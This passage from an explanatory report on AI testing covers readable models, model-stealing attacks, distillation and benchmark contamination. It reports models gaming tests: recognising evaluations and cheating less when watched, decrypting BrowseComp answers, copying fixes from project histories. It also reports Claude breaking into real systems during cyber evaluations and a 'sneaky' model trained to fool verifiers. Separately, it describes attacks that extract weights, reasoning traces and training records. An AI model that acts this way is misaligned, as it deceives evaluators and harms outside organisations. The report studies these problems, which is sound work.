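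Larger and more recent studies compare models on many tables of data. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) modified a neural network called TabICL so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of known cases. A loan officer could see which past borrowers most affected a prediction. Across 55 datasets, the best modified version averaged 82.88% accuracy, compared with 83.05% for the original and 83.33% for several copies combined. The differences were not statistically significant. However, a neural network still determines which borrowers count as alike, and the officer can't see how. The study shows that a model can allow this limited kind of inspection with little loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show that a fully readable model would be as accurate.

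*XNNTab* (2025) found larger differences. It compared three unreadable models with logistic regression, decision trees and its own neural network, which uses a technique for separating a network's internal features. It classes these last three as fully interpretable. It scored the models by macro F1, which has a maximum of 1 and is high when a model finds most members of every class with few false alarms. Boosted trees beat the best readable model on six of seven datasets, by 0.004 to 0.064. Logistic regression came within 0.015 of boosted trees on one dataset, but on another it scored 0.358 while boosted trees scored 0.974.

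| Task | Measure | Best readable model | Best unreadable model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from pneumonia | AUROC | 0.858 | 0.849 | Caruana and colleagues |
| Return to hospital | AUROC | 0.783 | 0.784 | Caruana and colleagues |
| 55 tables, average | Accuracy | 82.88% | 83.33% | *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models* |
| Seven tables, largest gap | Macro F1 | 0.878 | 0.942 | *XNNTab* |
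| Recognising letters (2001) | Accuracy | 87.6% | 96.6% | Breiman |

These numbers depend on what the researchers chose to try. Breiman's readable model was a single CART tree. Caruana and colleagues and *XNNTab* presented new readable models, so the researchers in both cases had a strong incentive to tune them well.

### The asthma rule

The pneumonia data also show why a test score can be misleading. In the 1990s, researchers had used them to decide which patients could safely stay at home. Their most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of pneumonia records, the network had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much bigger difference than any in the 2015 comparison. The researchers still decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients.

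The reason came from a different model, a set of readable rules learned from one of the datasets. One rule linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true of the records because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that was saving them.

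A standard accuracy test could not have exposed the problem. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, so the asthmatics among them had also received intensive care and mostly survived. A model would therefore score better by rating them as low-risk. The test measured how well a model predicted deaths under the hospitals' usual treatment, but the project's goal was to predict who would die without it. Testing on more patients of the same kind would have made the results more precise without correcting this error.

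The researchers assumed that the neural network had also learned the rule that asthma lowered the risk, and they knew ways to remove it. They rejected the network because it might have learned similar rules that nobody had thought of. For instance, pregnant women might also get more intensive care, so the network might have learned a rule that pregnancy protects against pneumonia. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma rule too, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

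Their caution seems to have been justified. Two decades later, the model by Caruana and colleagues predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 talk, Caruana said he believed the old network had also learned such rules about chest pain and heart disease. The rule-based system hadn't contained those rules, so the project could have repaired the asthma rule and still used a dangerous model.

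A tester with black-box access could have found the asthma rule by submitting pairs of patients who differed only in asthma, as in the loan example, but would have had to think of asthma first. With the readable model, a doctor can go through all 56 pictures and notice things nobody was looking for. The doctor still has to know what is medically implausible, and experiments on whether people understand what they are shown give mixed results. We also can't tell from this case how common such rules are, since the network was never used to treat anyone.

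### What legibility costs in language models

Researchers can compare readable scorecards with unreadable models at predicting loan defaults, but they can't do the same for language models because no scorecard can write an essay or repair a program. They instead ask how much performance a language model loses when some part of its work is made easier to follow.

One such part is the solution a model writes out. Training a model only to reach correct answers can make its solutions harder to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to prevent this with a game between models. A small "verifier" learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger "helpful" model learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" one learned to write incorrect solutions that fooled it. They repeated the training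 over several rounds so that the verifier learned from the sneaky model's solutions and became harder to fool.

The helpful model became more accurate during training. People with limited time also got better at judging its solutions, although they had played no part in the game. They got worse at judging the sneaky model's solutions, so the same method can also produce a model whose wrong solutions are more convincing. Training for correct answers alone might have raised the helpful model's accuracy further, and that difference would be the accuracy lost by training for legibility as well.

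A more ambitious approach is to make the network itself easier to read. In an ordinary language model, each weight takes part in many unrelated tasks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, an OpenAI study, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained models in which most weights had to be zero. They then looked for the smallest part of each network, or "circuit", that could perform a given simple task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on its task, which is good evidence that the circuit performed the task in the full network.

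This comparison held the quality of prediction roughly constant, so it doesn't show the disadvantage of using fewer weights. A network that can use only a few of its weights has less capacity, and a developer has to compensate with a larger network or more training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes such models as keeping "some" of their ability with language. The study found explanations for a substantial share of the individual nonzero weights, far more than in ordinary networks. It used small models, including one trained on simple stories and one that writes code. So far, the method has produced readable networks for simple tasks, and it is a long way from producing a readable version of a leading commercial model.

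Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with connections that translate between the two. If this worked at scale, users could keep the more capable model while testers studied the sparse one. But the sparse model would be a kind of post-hoc explanation, so testers would need to check that it matched the original on the inputs they cared about.

The easiest thing to read is the reasoning that many models write before they answer, often called a chain of thought. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scored this reasoning on whether a person could follow it and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored highly on difficult problems. This suggests that developers sacrificed little to get readable reasoning at that time, because the models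 produced it without special effort. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, warn that changes in training or design could end this, and that their measure doesn't test models that try to hide their reasoning.

If readable reasoning starts to require a tradeoff, developers may have to use more computation to get it. Suppose a small model can match a large one by writing out eight times as much reasoning, and each word takes a fifth as much computation. The small model would then use 60% more computation per answer, with no loss of accuracy. Whether that was worthwhile would depend on how much more a monitor could catch by reading the longer reasoning. Developers could also train models directly for readable reasoning, as *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes, but this would take extra training and might make the model less capable.

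### Which tasks make inspection expensive

In lending, criminal justice and much of medicine, people try to predict uncertain events from tables of meaningful facts. A developer who claims to need an unreadable model for such a task should have to show how its accuracy compares with that of readable models. As an easy first check, Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard methods to see whether they score about the same. If they do, a readable model of similar accuracy may well exist and is worth looking for. Rudin would go further and require anyone who introduces an unreadable model for a high-stakes decision to report how well readable ones performed.

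Even a small difference of 0.45 percentage points, as between the best models in the 55-table comparison, would mean 4,500 extra mistakes per million decisions if it were real and held for a given task. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, argue that readable models sometimes predict less accurately, in medicine and elsewhere, and that it is better to accept this openly than to rely on explanations of unreadable models. A hospital might reasonably choose the more accurate model for tasks where errors are easy to notice and correct, but the readable one for tasks where a rule hidden in the model could kill people.

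In some tables the outcome depends much less on chance, and there the gap in accuracy can be large. On Breiman's letter data, which had only 16 columns, the forest made about a quarter as many errors as the tree. In medicine, the forest halved the tree's error rate on Breiman's breast cancer data but barely reduced it on the diabetes data. Because the gap can vary this much within one field, a developer has to compare the models on its own data.

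For images, the most accurate models are complex neural networks, but developers can make some of their reasoning visible. Rudin describes a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head or throat of a particular sparrow. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. A tester can see which comparisons determined the answer, but not why the network rated two patches of feathers as similar. Developers can often let testers read a language model's written reasoning without giving up much, but letting them read the network that produced it still requires a much simpler model.

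## Experiments on what access gives away to attackers and copiers

Eleven queries are enough to copy the lender's model. Nobody can solve a commercial language model's equations in the same way, but researchers have recovered some of the weights of such models through ordinary paid access.

### One layer of a commercial model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries. The last layer produces these scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers, whose length is the model's width. Because so many scores come from so few numbers, they fit a pattern, and someone who collects enough scores can use it to work out the width and then the weights of the last layer.

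Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tried this on OpenAI's models with the company's permission. They recovered the last layer of the ada model for about $4 and of the larger babbage model for about $12. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo they measured only the width, which cost up to $200 for one and $800 for the other. They estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost about $2,000 for the first and $8,000 for the second. OpenAI confirmed that all the widths were right.

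The recovered weights were nearly identical to the real ones, apart from a mathematical transformation that the attack can't determine. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers. Their result shows that paid access can leak exact information about a model, but it gives little reason to think anyone could copy a whole model this way.

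The attack used two features of the paid service. One reports the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and the other lets customers raise or lower any token's score. Carlini and colleagues warned the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Such changes also affect honest customers, some of whom use the score adjustment to control what a model writes. Adding noise to the probabilities would make them less useful to customers. Hiding the probabilities wouldn't have stopped the attack, because the researchers could still work out each score with about four queries. Letting customers use only one feature at a time would have made the attack about ten times as expensive.

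Testers also use these outputs, as a form of grey-box access. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), which independently reported the same leak, describes further uses. The pattern in the scores identifies a model, so auditors can check which model is answering and customers can detect some kinds of update. This would make it harder for a company to give testers one model and customers another, although the company could avoid detection by altering only the earlier layers. The paper concluded that these benefits outweigh the harm and that providers need not change their services.

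That seems reasonable if only one layer of weights is at risk, but scores can also reveal things about the material a model is processing. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the 20 highest scores were enough to predict details nobody had asked the model about. The predictions were better than chance, which is a low bar, but they needed as few as 100 examples.

### Explanations and the people in the training data

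Explanations can expose the people whose records a developer used for training. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learned that a neighbour's record was in the training data would also learn the diagnosis.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, measured this risk for gradients, the lists of numbers that show how strongly each input affects the output. They trained networks on half of a set of records and then tried to tell the two halves apart, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. A network usually becomes confident about the records it learns from, so small changes to those records have little effect on its output. They therefore guessed that a record was in the training data if the numbers in its gradient varied little.

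| Records | Inputs | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Did gradients reveal membership? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers' purchases | 600 | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 6,170 | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 3,072 | 97% | 29% | No |
| Photographs in 10 classes | 3,072 | 93% | 53% | No |
| Diabetic patients | 127 | 64% | 61% | No |
| Census records | 104 | 85% | 85% | No |

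The networks for the diabetic patients and the census records did about as well on new records as on the ones used in training, so an attacker had little difference to detect. The networks for photographs had clearly memorised some of their training data, but the attack failed on them because gradients differ so much from one picture to the next. In tests on artificial data, an attacker could learn almost nothing from gradients when records had fewer than about 100 inputs. The lender's model has ten inputs, so it would probably be safe from this attack.

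The gradient did not help an attacker who already knew the correct answer for a record and could see how much probability the model gave it. With two other explanation methods, which average the model's behaviour over many altered versions of an input, the attacker did no better than guessing. Shokri and colleagues think this may be a defect. The altered inputs are often unlike any real record, so these methods may fail to show that the model has memorised someone's data, which a good explanation ought to show.

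Explanations that list the most influential training records were far riskier. Shokri and colleagues asked for the five records that most influenced each prediction. When they entered a training record, the list included that record for 63% of the diabetic patients and 21% of the people in the census data. In these cases the attacker doesn't have to guess whether a person's record was in the training data, because the explanation contains it. The modified network described earlier can show a loan officer the past borrowers who most affected a prediction. It would create the same problem if the lender sent that list to applicants.

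People with unusual records were often more exposed, but belonging to a small group doesn't always increase the risk. In the hospital data, the lists revealed every child under ten, and there were only about four of them in each training set of 2,000. In the census data, the lists revealed 40% of Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, but only 16% of Black people and 1% of teenagers, compared with an average of 21%.

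Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and found no type of explanation that was always unsafe. One type tells a refused loan applicant what change would have led to approval. On one set of home-loan data, an attack using such advice identified 5.13% of the people in the training data while wrongly picking out 1% of the others. On several other datasets it did little better than guessing. Such advice can also help someone copy a model, and with 1,000 queries attackers built a copy that agreed with the original on about 93% of census records.

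Developers can reduce these leaks without giving up explanations. One study in the review covered 15 explanation methods and cut leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. Switching explanations off may not be enough, since some attackers can build their own from the model's answers.

Readable models may carry a privacy risk of their own. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a study in which attackers identified training records more often from decision trees, and from simplified copies of unreadable models, than from the unreadable models themselves. Before publishing a readable model, a developer should check how closely it fits individual training records.

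### Copying a model by talking to it

In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities. This doesn't require access to the original model's weights. AI companies distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but a rival can also do it without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused three Chinese companies of distilling its model Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. By September, Anthropic's new total was nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, according to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (2026).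 Anthropic attributed 151 million of these, all between May and July, to Alibaba.

Three US security agencies made similar accusations the same month in a joint advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They said that six companies had taken billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy.

The accusers have an interest in the matter. Anthropic used its February report to argue for limits on chip exports to China, which it already supported. Its attributions rest on account records and network data that outsiders can't check. The number of exchanges reflects how much the copiers collected, but it may be a poor guide to how much their models improved. Still, traffic on this scale is hard to explain as ordinary use, and the agencies agree with Anthropic about who was behind it.

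These campaigns needed only black-box access. As with the lender's exact scores, keeping auditors away from the model doesn't stop this kind of copying if the public can buy its answers. But measures against copying can make testing harder. Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education and security research because the copiers had often used such accounts. It also looks for huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at one narrow ability. Many legitimate tests consist of such prompts, so a tester without a special arrangement could easily be mistaken for a copier.

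### Hiding the model's reasoning

A model's written reasoning is especially valuable for distillation because it shows how to reach an answer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now withhold it from customers or show only a summary. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, explains that OpenAI does this because the reasoning may contain information that isn't in the model's answer and could help others reproduce the model's abilities.

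Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, showed that the text could still be recovered at all three companies in July 2026. They had no originals to compare it with, but in a test on 120 programming problems, the recovered text was, for most inputs, close to the length the companies had reported. They told the companies before publishing. OpenAI reports that a campaign to extract its models' reasoning began in the first week of July, and that the people behind it never broke the company's encryption.

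Hiding the reasoning also created a privacy problem. The companies send the text to customers in encrypted form instead of storing it themselves. Some customers had published records of their sessions, and they couldn't remove secrets from the encrypted parts because they couldn't read them. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 of these passages and found 367 pieces of personal information and 182 passwords or other credentials.

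Testers lose evidence when developers hide a model's reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues found dangerous information in the reasoning of models whose visible answers refused a harmful request. A tester who sees only the answer would record a safe refusal. Outsiders also need the developer to give them the reasoning text before they can measure how readable it is, as the Google DeepMind researchers did.

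Some testers still get access under special arrangements, but access for everyone else is becoming more restricted. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have reduced the amount of data copiers collect by 90 to 99%. The reduction is measured in reasoning tokens extracted, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) puts false alarms at under 0.1%, but adds that Anthropic may charge customers for requests it wrongly blocks. At that false-alarm rate, a tester who sent 100,000 prompts would have fewer than 100 wrongly blocked. Someone studying how the model reasons would probably have more blocked, because their questions resemble the ones Anthropic is trying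 to stop.

### Testers as a point of exposure

Every tester with special access is another target for thieves. For example, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a report described in its *Progress Report* (2026). It also had private information about how the companies used those models.

In August, METR (2026) reported two security incidents. The first began in March, when a researcher put an AI-written program on the internet with a fault that switched off its login check. An attacker found it and stole a key that gave access to an AI company's models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of computing with the key. METR didn't notice at first because its own tests use so much computing and the company had provided the credit for free. The key worked only for public models,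 and the researcher had no access to anything sensitive.

The second incident came closer to the companies' secrets. In May, attackers searched METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff, possibly to gain access to unreleased models. Around the same time, a fault in a website for viewing test records let anyone who found it see unpublished data. The database should have held only data from public models, but someone had included sensitive model data by mistake. An independent researcher found and reported the fault. The attackers had tried the same part of the site, but METR found no sign that they had found the fault or seen any private data.

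METR sorts its data into four classes by sensitivity. The most sensitive class is business secrets, such as how a company designs and trains its models. The second includes hidden reasoning, outputs from private models and keys to models without safeguards. If the attackers had succeeded in May, they would have got records of what some models had written, which could have been embarrassing or useful to a rival but would not have allowed anyone to run the models. METR describes its own mistakes in some detail, which makes its account more credible, though it changed some minor wording after showing the account to AI companies.

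Tests can also harm people who have nothing to do with them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which Claude reached the internet from an outside company's test environment, or while interacting with one, and broke into three organisations' real systems. Testers who handle capable models therefore have to contain them as well as guard against theft.

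These incidents are a reason to require good security from testers and to give them only what a test needs. They are a weaker reason to refuse access altogether, because neither METR incident exposed any model's weights and METR could cancel the stolen key.

### Is secrecy good protection?

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military code should stay secure even if the enemy captured the system. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later stated the principle as "the enemy knows the system being used." Security engineers still assume that an attacker knows the design, and they disparage systems that rely on a secret design as "security by obscurity."

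Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, apply this experience to AI. They accept that hiding a design can make an attacker's work harder, but object to secrecy as the main defence. A flaw exists whether or not anyone has described it, and a company that relies on secrecy may feel safer than it is. Publishing the flaw lets more people look for a solution and teaches other designers to avoid it. Hall and colleagues recommend that researchers first tell the company privately, then publish after it has had time to respond.

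The cases above mostly support them. Two groups independently found the leak in the scores of language models, so silence would not have kept it secret for long. Carlini and colleagues told the companies first, and the companies changed their services. An outsider found the security flaw at METR before the attackers did any known harm with it. The encrypted reasoning is the clearest example of the danger Hall and colleagues describe, because customers published their own passwords in text they believed was safe to share.

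But all these faults were in the software around the models, which the companies could change. Faults in a model itself are harder to repair. Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, report the views of a workshop of security, AI and legal experts. Repairing a model may require expensive retraining, which can make it worse at ordinary tasks, and sometimes no repair is possible. Developers may then keep using a model with a known flaw, and publishing the details of an attack could help attackers for years. This gives researchers a stronger reason to describe the flaw in general terms, without the method.

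Kerckhoffs's rule still allows one secret, the key to the code, because its owner can replace it after a leak. A developer can't undo the theft of a model's weights this way. It can train a new model, but the thief can keep running the old one and remove its safeguards, and nobody can monitor how the thief uses it. Hall and colleagues don't ask companies to publish every detail of their systems, and a company could follow their advice on design, known flaws and test results while guarding its weights closely. The danger of leaked weights is therefore a good reason to have testers inspect a model on the developer's own machines, but not to keep its training methods or safety records from them.

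## Experiments on what happens to scores when tests are published

Anyone can download many of the best-known tests of language models, so developers often know the questions in advance. A high score may mean that the model is good, that it saw the answers during training, or that the developer tried many versions and reported the luckiest. Some models also recognise tests and may behave differently when they do.

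### Rebuilding a test with new questions

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, studied how far contamination had raised scores on GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. They built a new test of 1,205 similar problems, written by people without help from AI.

The new problems seem to have matched the old ones well. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Other people solved an average of 4.36 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.07 old ones. Two language models whose training data predated GSM8k also did about equally well on both sets.

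Among later models, the worst scored 8% lower on the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact wording of the old problems tended to lose more, which suggests that they had memorised some of it, although the relationship was loose. The leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, lost little or nothing. Zhang and colleagues think these models had learned to do the arithmetic whether or not they had seen the questions. They note that Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a gap, and its developer is unlikely to have kept the test out of that model's training data alone. Even Phi-2, which lost 6%, solved more than half of the new problems.

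By June 2024, however, the best models already scored over 95% on GSM8k, so memorising answers could have raised their scores only slightly. Memorisation could raise scores more on a harder test.

### Repairs the models had already seen

SWE-bench Verified is a harder test, made of 500 real bugs in open-source software. The model has to fix each bug, and hidden checks then run on the result. The bugs and the original programmers' fixes are on the internet, where AI developers collect training data. OpenAI released the test in August 2024, and it became a standard measure of programming ability.

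In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model questioned three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or the task's wording in some cases. Google's model did so when given only a task's ID number. OpenAI had also noticed that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. One of them required an option called "edit_only", which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the option from a later version of the software.

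This proves that the models had seen some of the material, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. Chen, Yang and colleagues estimated the effect in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) by disguising the software. They renamed files and functions, rearranged the code and rewrote parts of it, while leaving the fault and the program's behaviour unchanged.

| Model | Tasks | Original code | Disguised code |
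|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | All 500 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | All 500 | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | All 500 | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | The 300 with the clearest signs of leakage | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 110 newer tasks from another test | 17.3% | 17.3% |

The last row is a check on the method. Its 110 tasks appeared after the model's release, so the model couldn't have memorised them, and disguising the code didn't change its score. But the model solved only 19 of them, too few to rule out a drop of a few points.

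Renaming alone caused most of the loss. In one task, a model needed 37 steps to repair the original software and 217 to reach the same repair in the disguised version. The results are harder to interpret because a model can be familiar with a popular program without having memorised the answer to the task. That familiarity helps someone working on the same program. It doesn't help a company with private code, so the disguised score is probably the better guide for that company.

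*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) left the code unchanged and removed the tasks whose repairs were probably in the training data. On medium-difficulty tasks, the success rates of the ten best entries fell by more than a fifth of their original value. The effect shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, which fits the earlier finding that stronger models depend less on memory. Some of the fall may not come from contamination, because the remaining tasks may be harder for unrelated reasons. Chen and colleagues found larger effects in newer models, but they mostly tested small, cheap ones.

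A model with internet access can also look up the answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised BrowseComp, a published test of finding obscure information online, and decrypted its answers. Answers to such tests also leak through academic papers and blog posts. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, after some models copied solutions from the software projects' histories.

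### Reporting the best of many attempts

A developer can also raise its score without anyone seeing an answer. Suppose it has 27 versions of a model, each of which would get 50% of questions right in the long run. On a test of 1,000 questions, each version's score will differ from 50% by chance. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this difference, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.0158

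or about 1.6 percentage points. The highest of 27 independent scores is on average 2.0 standard errors above the true value. The developer can therefore expect its best version to score about 53.2%, and if it reports only that score, it gains about 3 points by luck. With two versions it would gain 0.9 points, and with ten, 2.4. If it gave the winner another 1,000 questions, the expected score would be 50% again.

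The gain is smaller if the versions mostly get the same questions right, because their scores then rise and fall together. Real versions also differ in quality, so the one with the highest score is probably better than average, but its score still tends to overestimate its quality.

On the website Chatbot Arena, users type a request, read the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions there before it released Llama 4. The site let some companies test privately and publish only the score they preferred. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories in the same period.

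The researchers tested this by submitting two identical copies of a model. One got a rating of 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. This difference was due to chance and fell within the ratings' margins of error. Two different versions of a larger model got 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The paper's simulations are less helpful because the reported figures conflict. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, while another gives about 50 points from twenty.

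Private testing also gives a company more user requests to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's final training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little improvement on other tasks. The model had become better at the kind of question that Arena users ask, without having seen the test's answers.

Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the site and had complained to its organisers about unequal treatment. The experiment with identical copies is still convincing, because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The site's scores are misleading because too little is public, so Singh and colleagues want it to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once. The same measures would help with published tests, since a developer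 can run them on as many versions as it likes without telling anyone.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it by showing 12 models records of 746 conversations and coding sessions and asking which came from tests and which from real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. In each of the three commercial model families they studied, the newest model did best. Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83, but on different records, so the results aren't directly comparable.

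A model that can spot a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. Li and colleagues cite reports from 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being tested in up to a third of certain safety tests, and that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. Chow (2026) reported in June, in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, that the rates for Chinese models had been near zero until recently but came close to those of American models within a few months. Counting such remarks can miss cases because a model may recognise a test without saying so, as Anthropic observed in Claude Mythos 5.

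Anthropic looked for signs of evaluation awareness in the internal activity of a later model, Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the test records, a judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic gave almost no indication of how the choices changed. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the test results are too favourable, or by how much.

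Experiments have produced mixed results on whether models behave differently when they appear to be tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models showed a difference of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests when they seemed to be under observation. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a note saying that the prompt was designed to test the model's behaviour greatly reduced the bias that the researchers were measuring. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result tentative because it comes from a few days' work. The figures also cover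 only one task.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, may explain some of the disagreement. It compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, whereas people usually fear that models will do better in them. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the test changed the results a great deal, and a false purpose moved them in the opposite direction from a true one. The notes in the two experiments with large effects also hinted at the purpose by mentioning a test of the model's behaviour.

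If Hsu and Arnesen are right, publishing what a test measures could distort its results even when the questions stay secret. Later models may be trained on the description and recognise the purpose of similar tasks. Nobody has yet shown how large this effect is. Secrecy won't prevent recognition entirely, because models can also recognise a test from its style. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside tester has refused to assess a model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

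### What goes wrong with a secret test

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI keeps almost entirely private. OpenAI's model o3 set a record on it in December 2024. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see them and their solutions, except for a set that Epoch AI was holding back.

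Epoch AI's contract had limited what it could say, and it admitted that it should have insisted on being open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. It added in the discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes him as saying that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on the problems OpenAI hadn't seen.

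None of this shows that OpenAI cheated, but a company that can read a test has an advantage even if it never trains on it, because it can see which skills the test requires and work on those. OpenAI's rivals took the test without that help, and readers of the score didn't know OpenAI had it. If the problems had been public, the companies would at least have been on equal terms.

Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. In June 2026, Epoch AI updated a test to address errors in 42% of its problems. Only 12 of the 338 problems are public, so few outsiders could have found these errors. By then, companies had been quoting scores on the test for more than a year.

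Public tests also contain many errors. When OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models often failed, it found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some of the hidden checks required a particular function name that the task never mentioned, so they rejected working repairs. These 138 were among the hardest tasks, and the flawed ones made up about 16% of the whole test, or more if the other tasks also contained flaws. OpenAI published these findings 18 months after the test's release, which suggests that publication alone doesn't lead anyone to check a test quickly. Publication does let others verify a criticism once someone has made it.

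OpenAI had told developers to use SWE-Bench Pro instead. A few months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in that test were also broken, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. The best models were by then passing 80.3% of the public tasks, so if 30% were broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks had checks so weak that an incomplete repair could pass, so errors in a test can raise scores as well as lower them.

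### Keeping a test secret and still checking it

Writing new questions is the most direct remedy for contamination, but it is expensive. Zhang and colleagues started with 2,108 arithmetic problems and discarded 903 of them to get a set that was correct and matched the original. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and each one needs checking. A tester with less money may have fewer questions and a less precise score. With 110 questions and a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 4.8 points, three times as large as with 1,000 questions.

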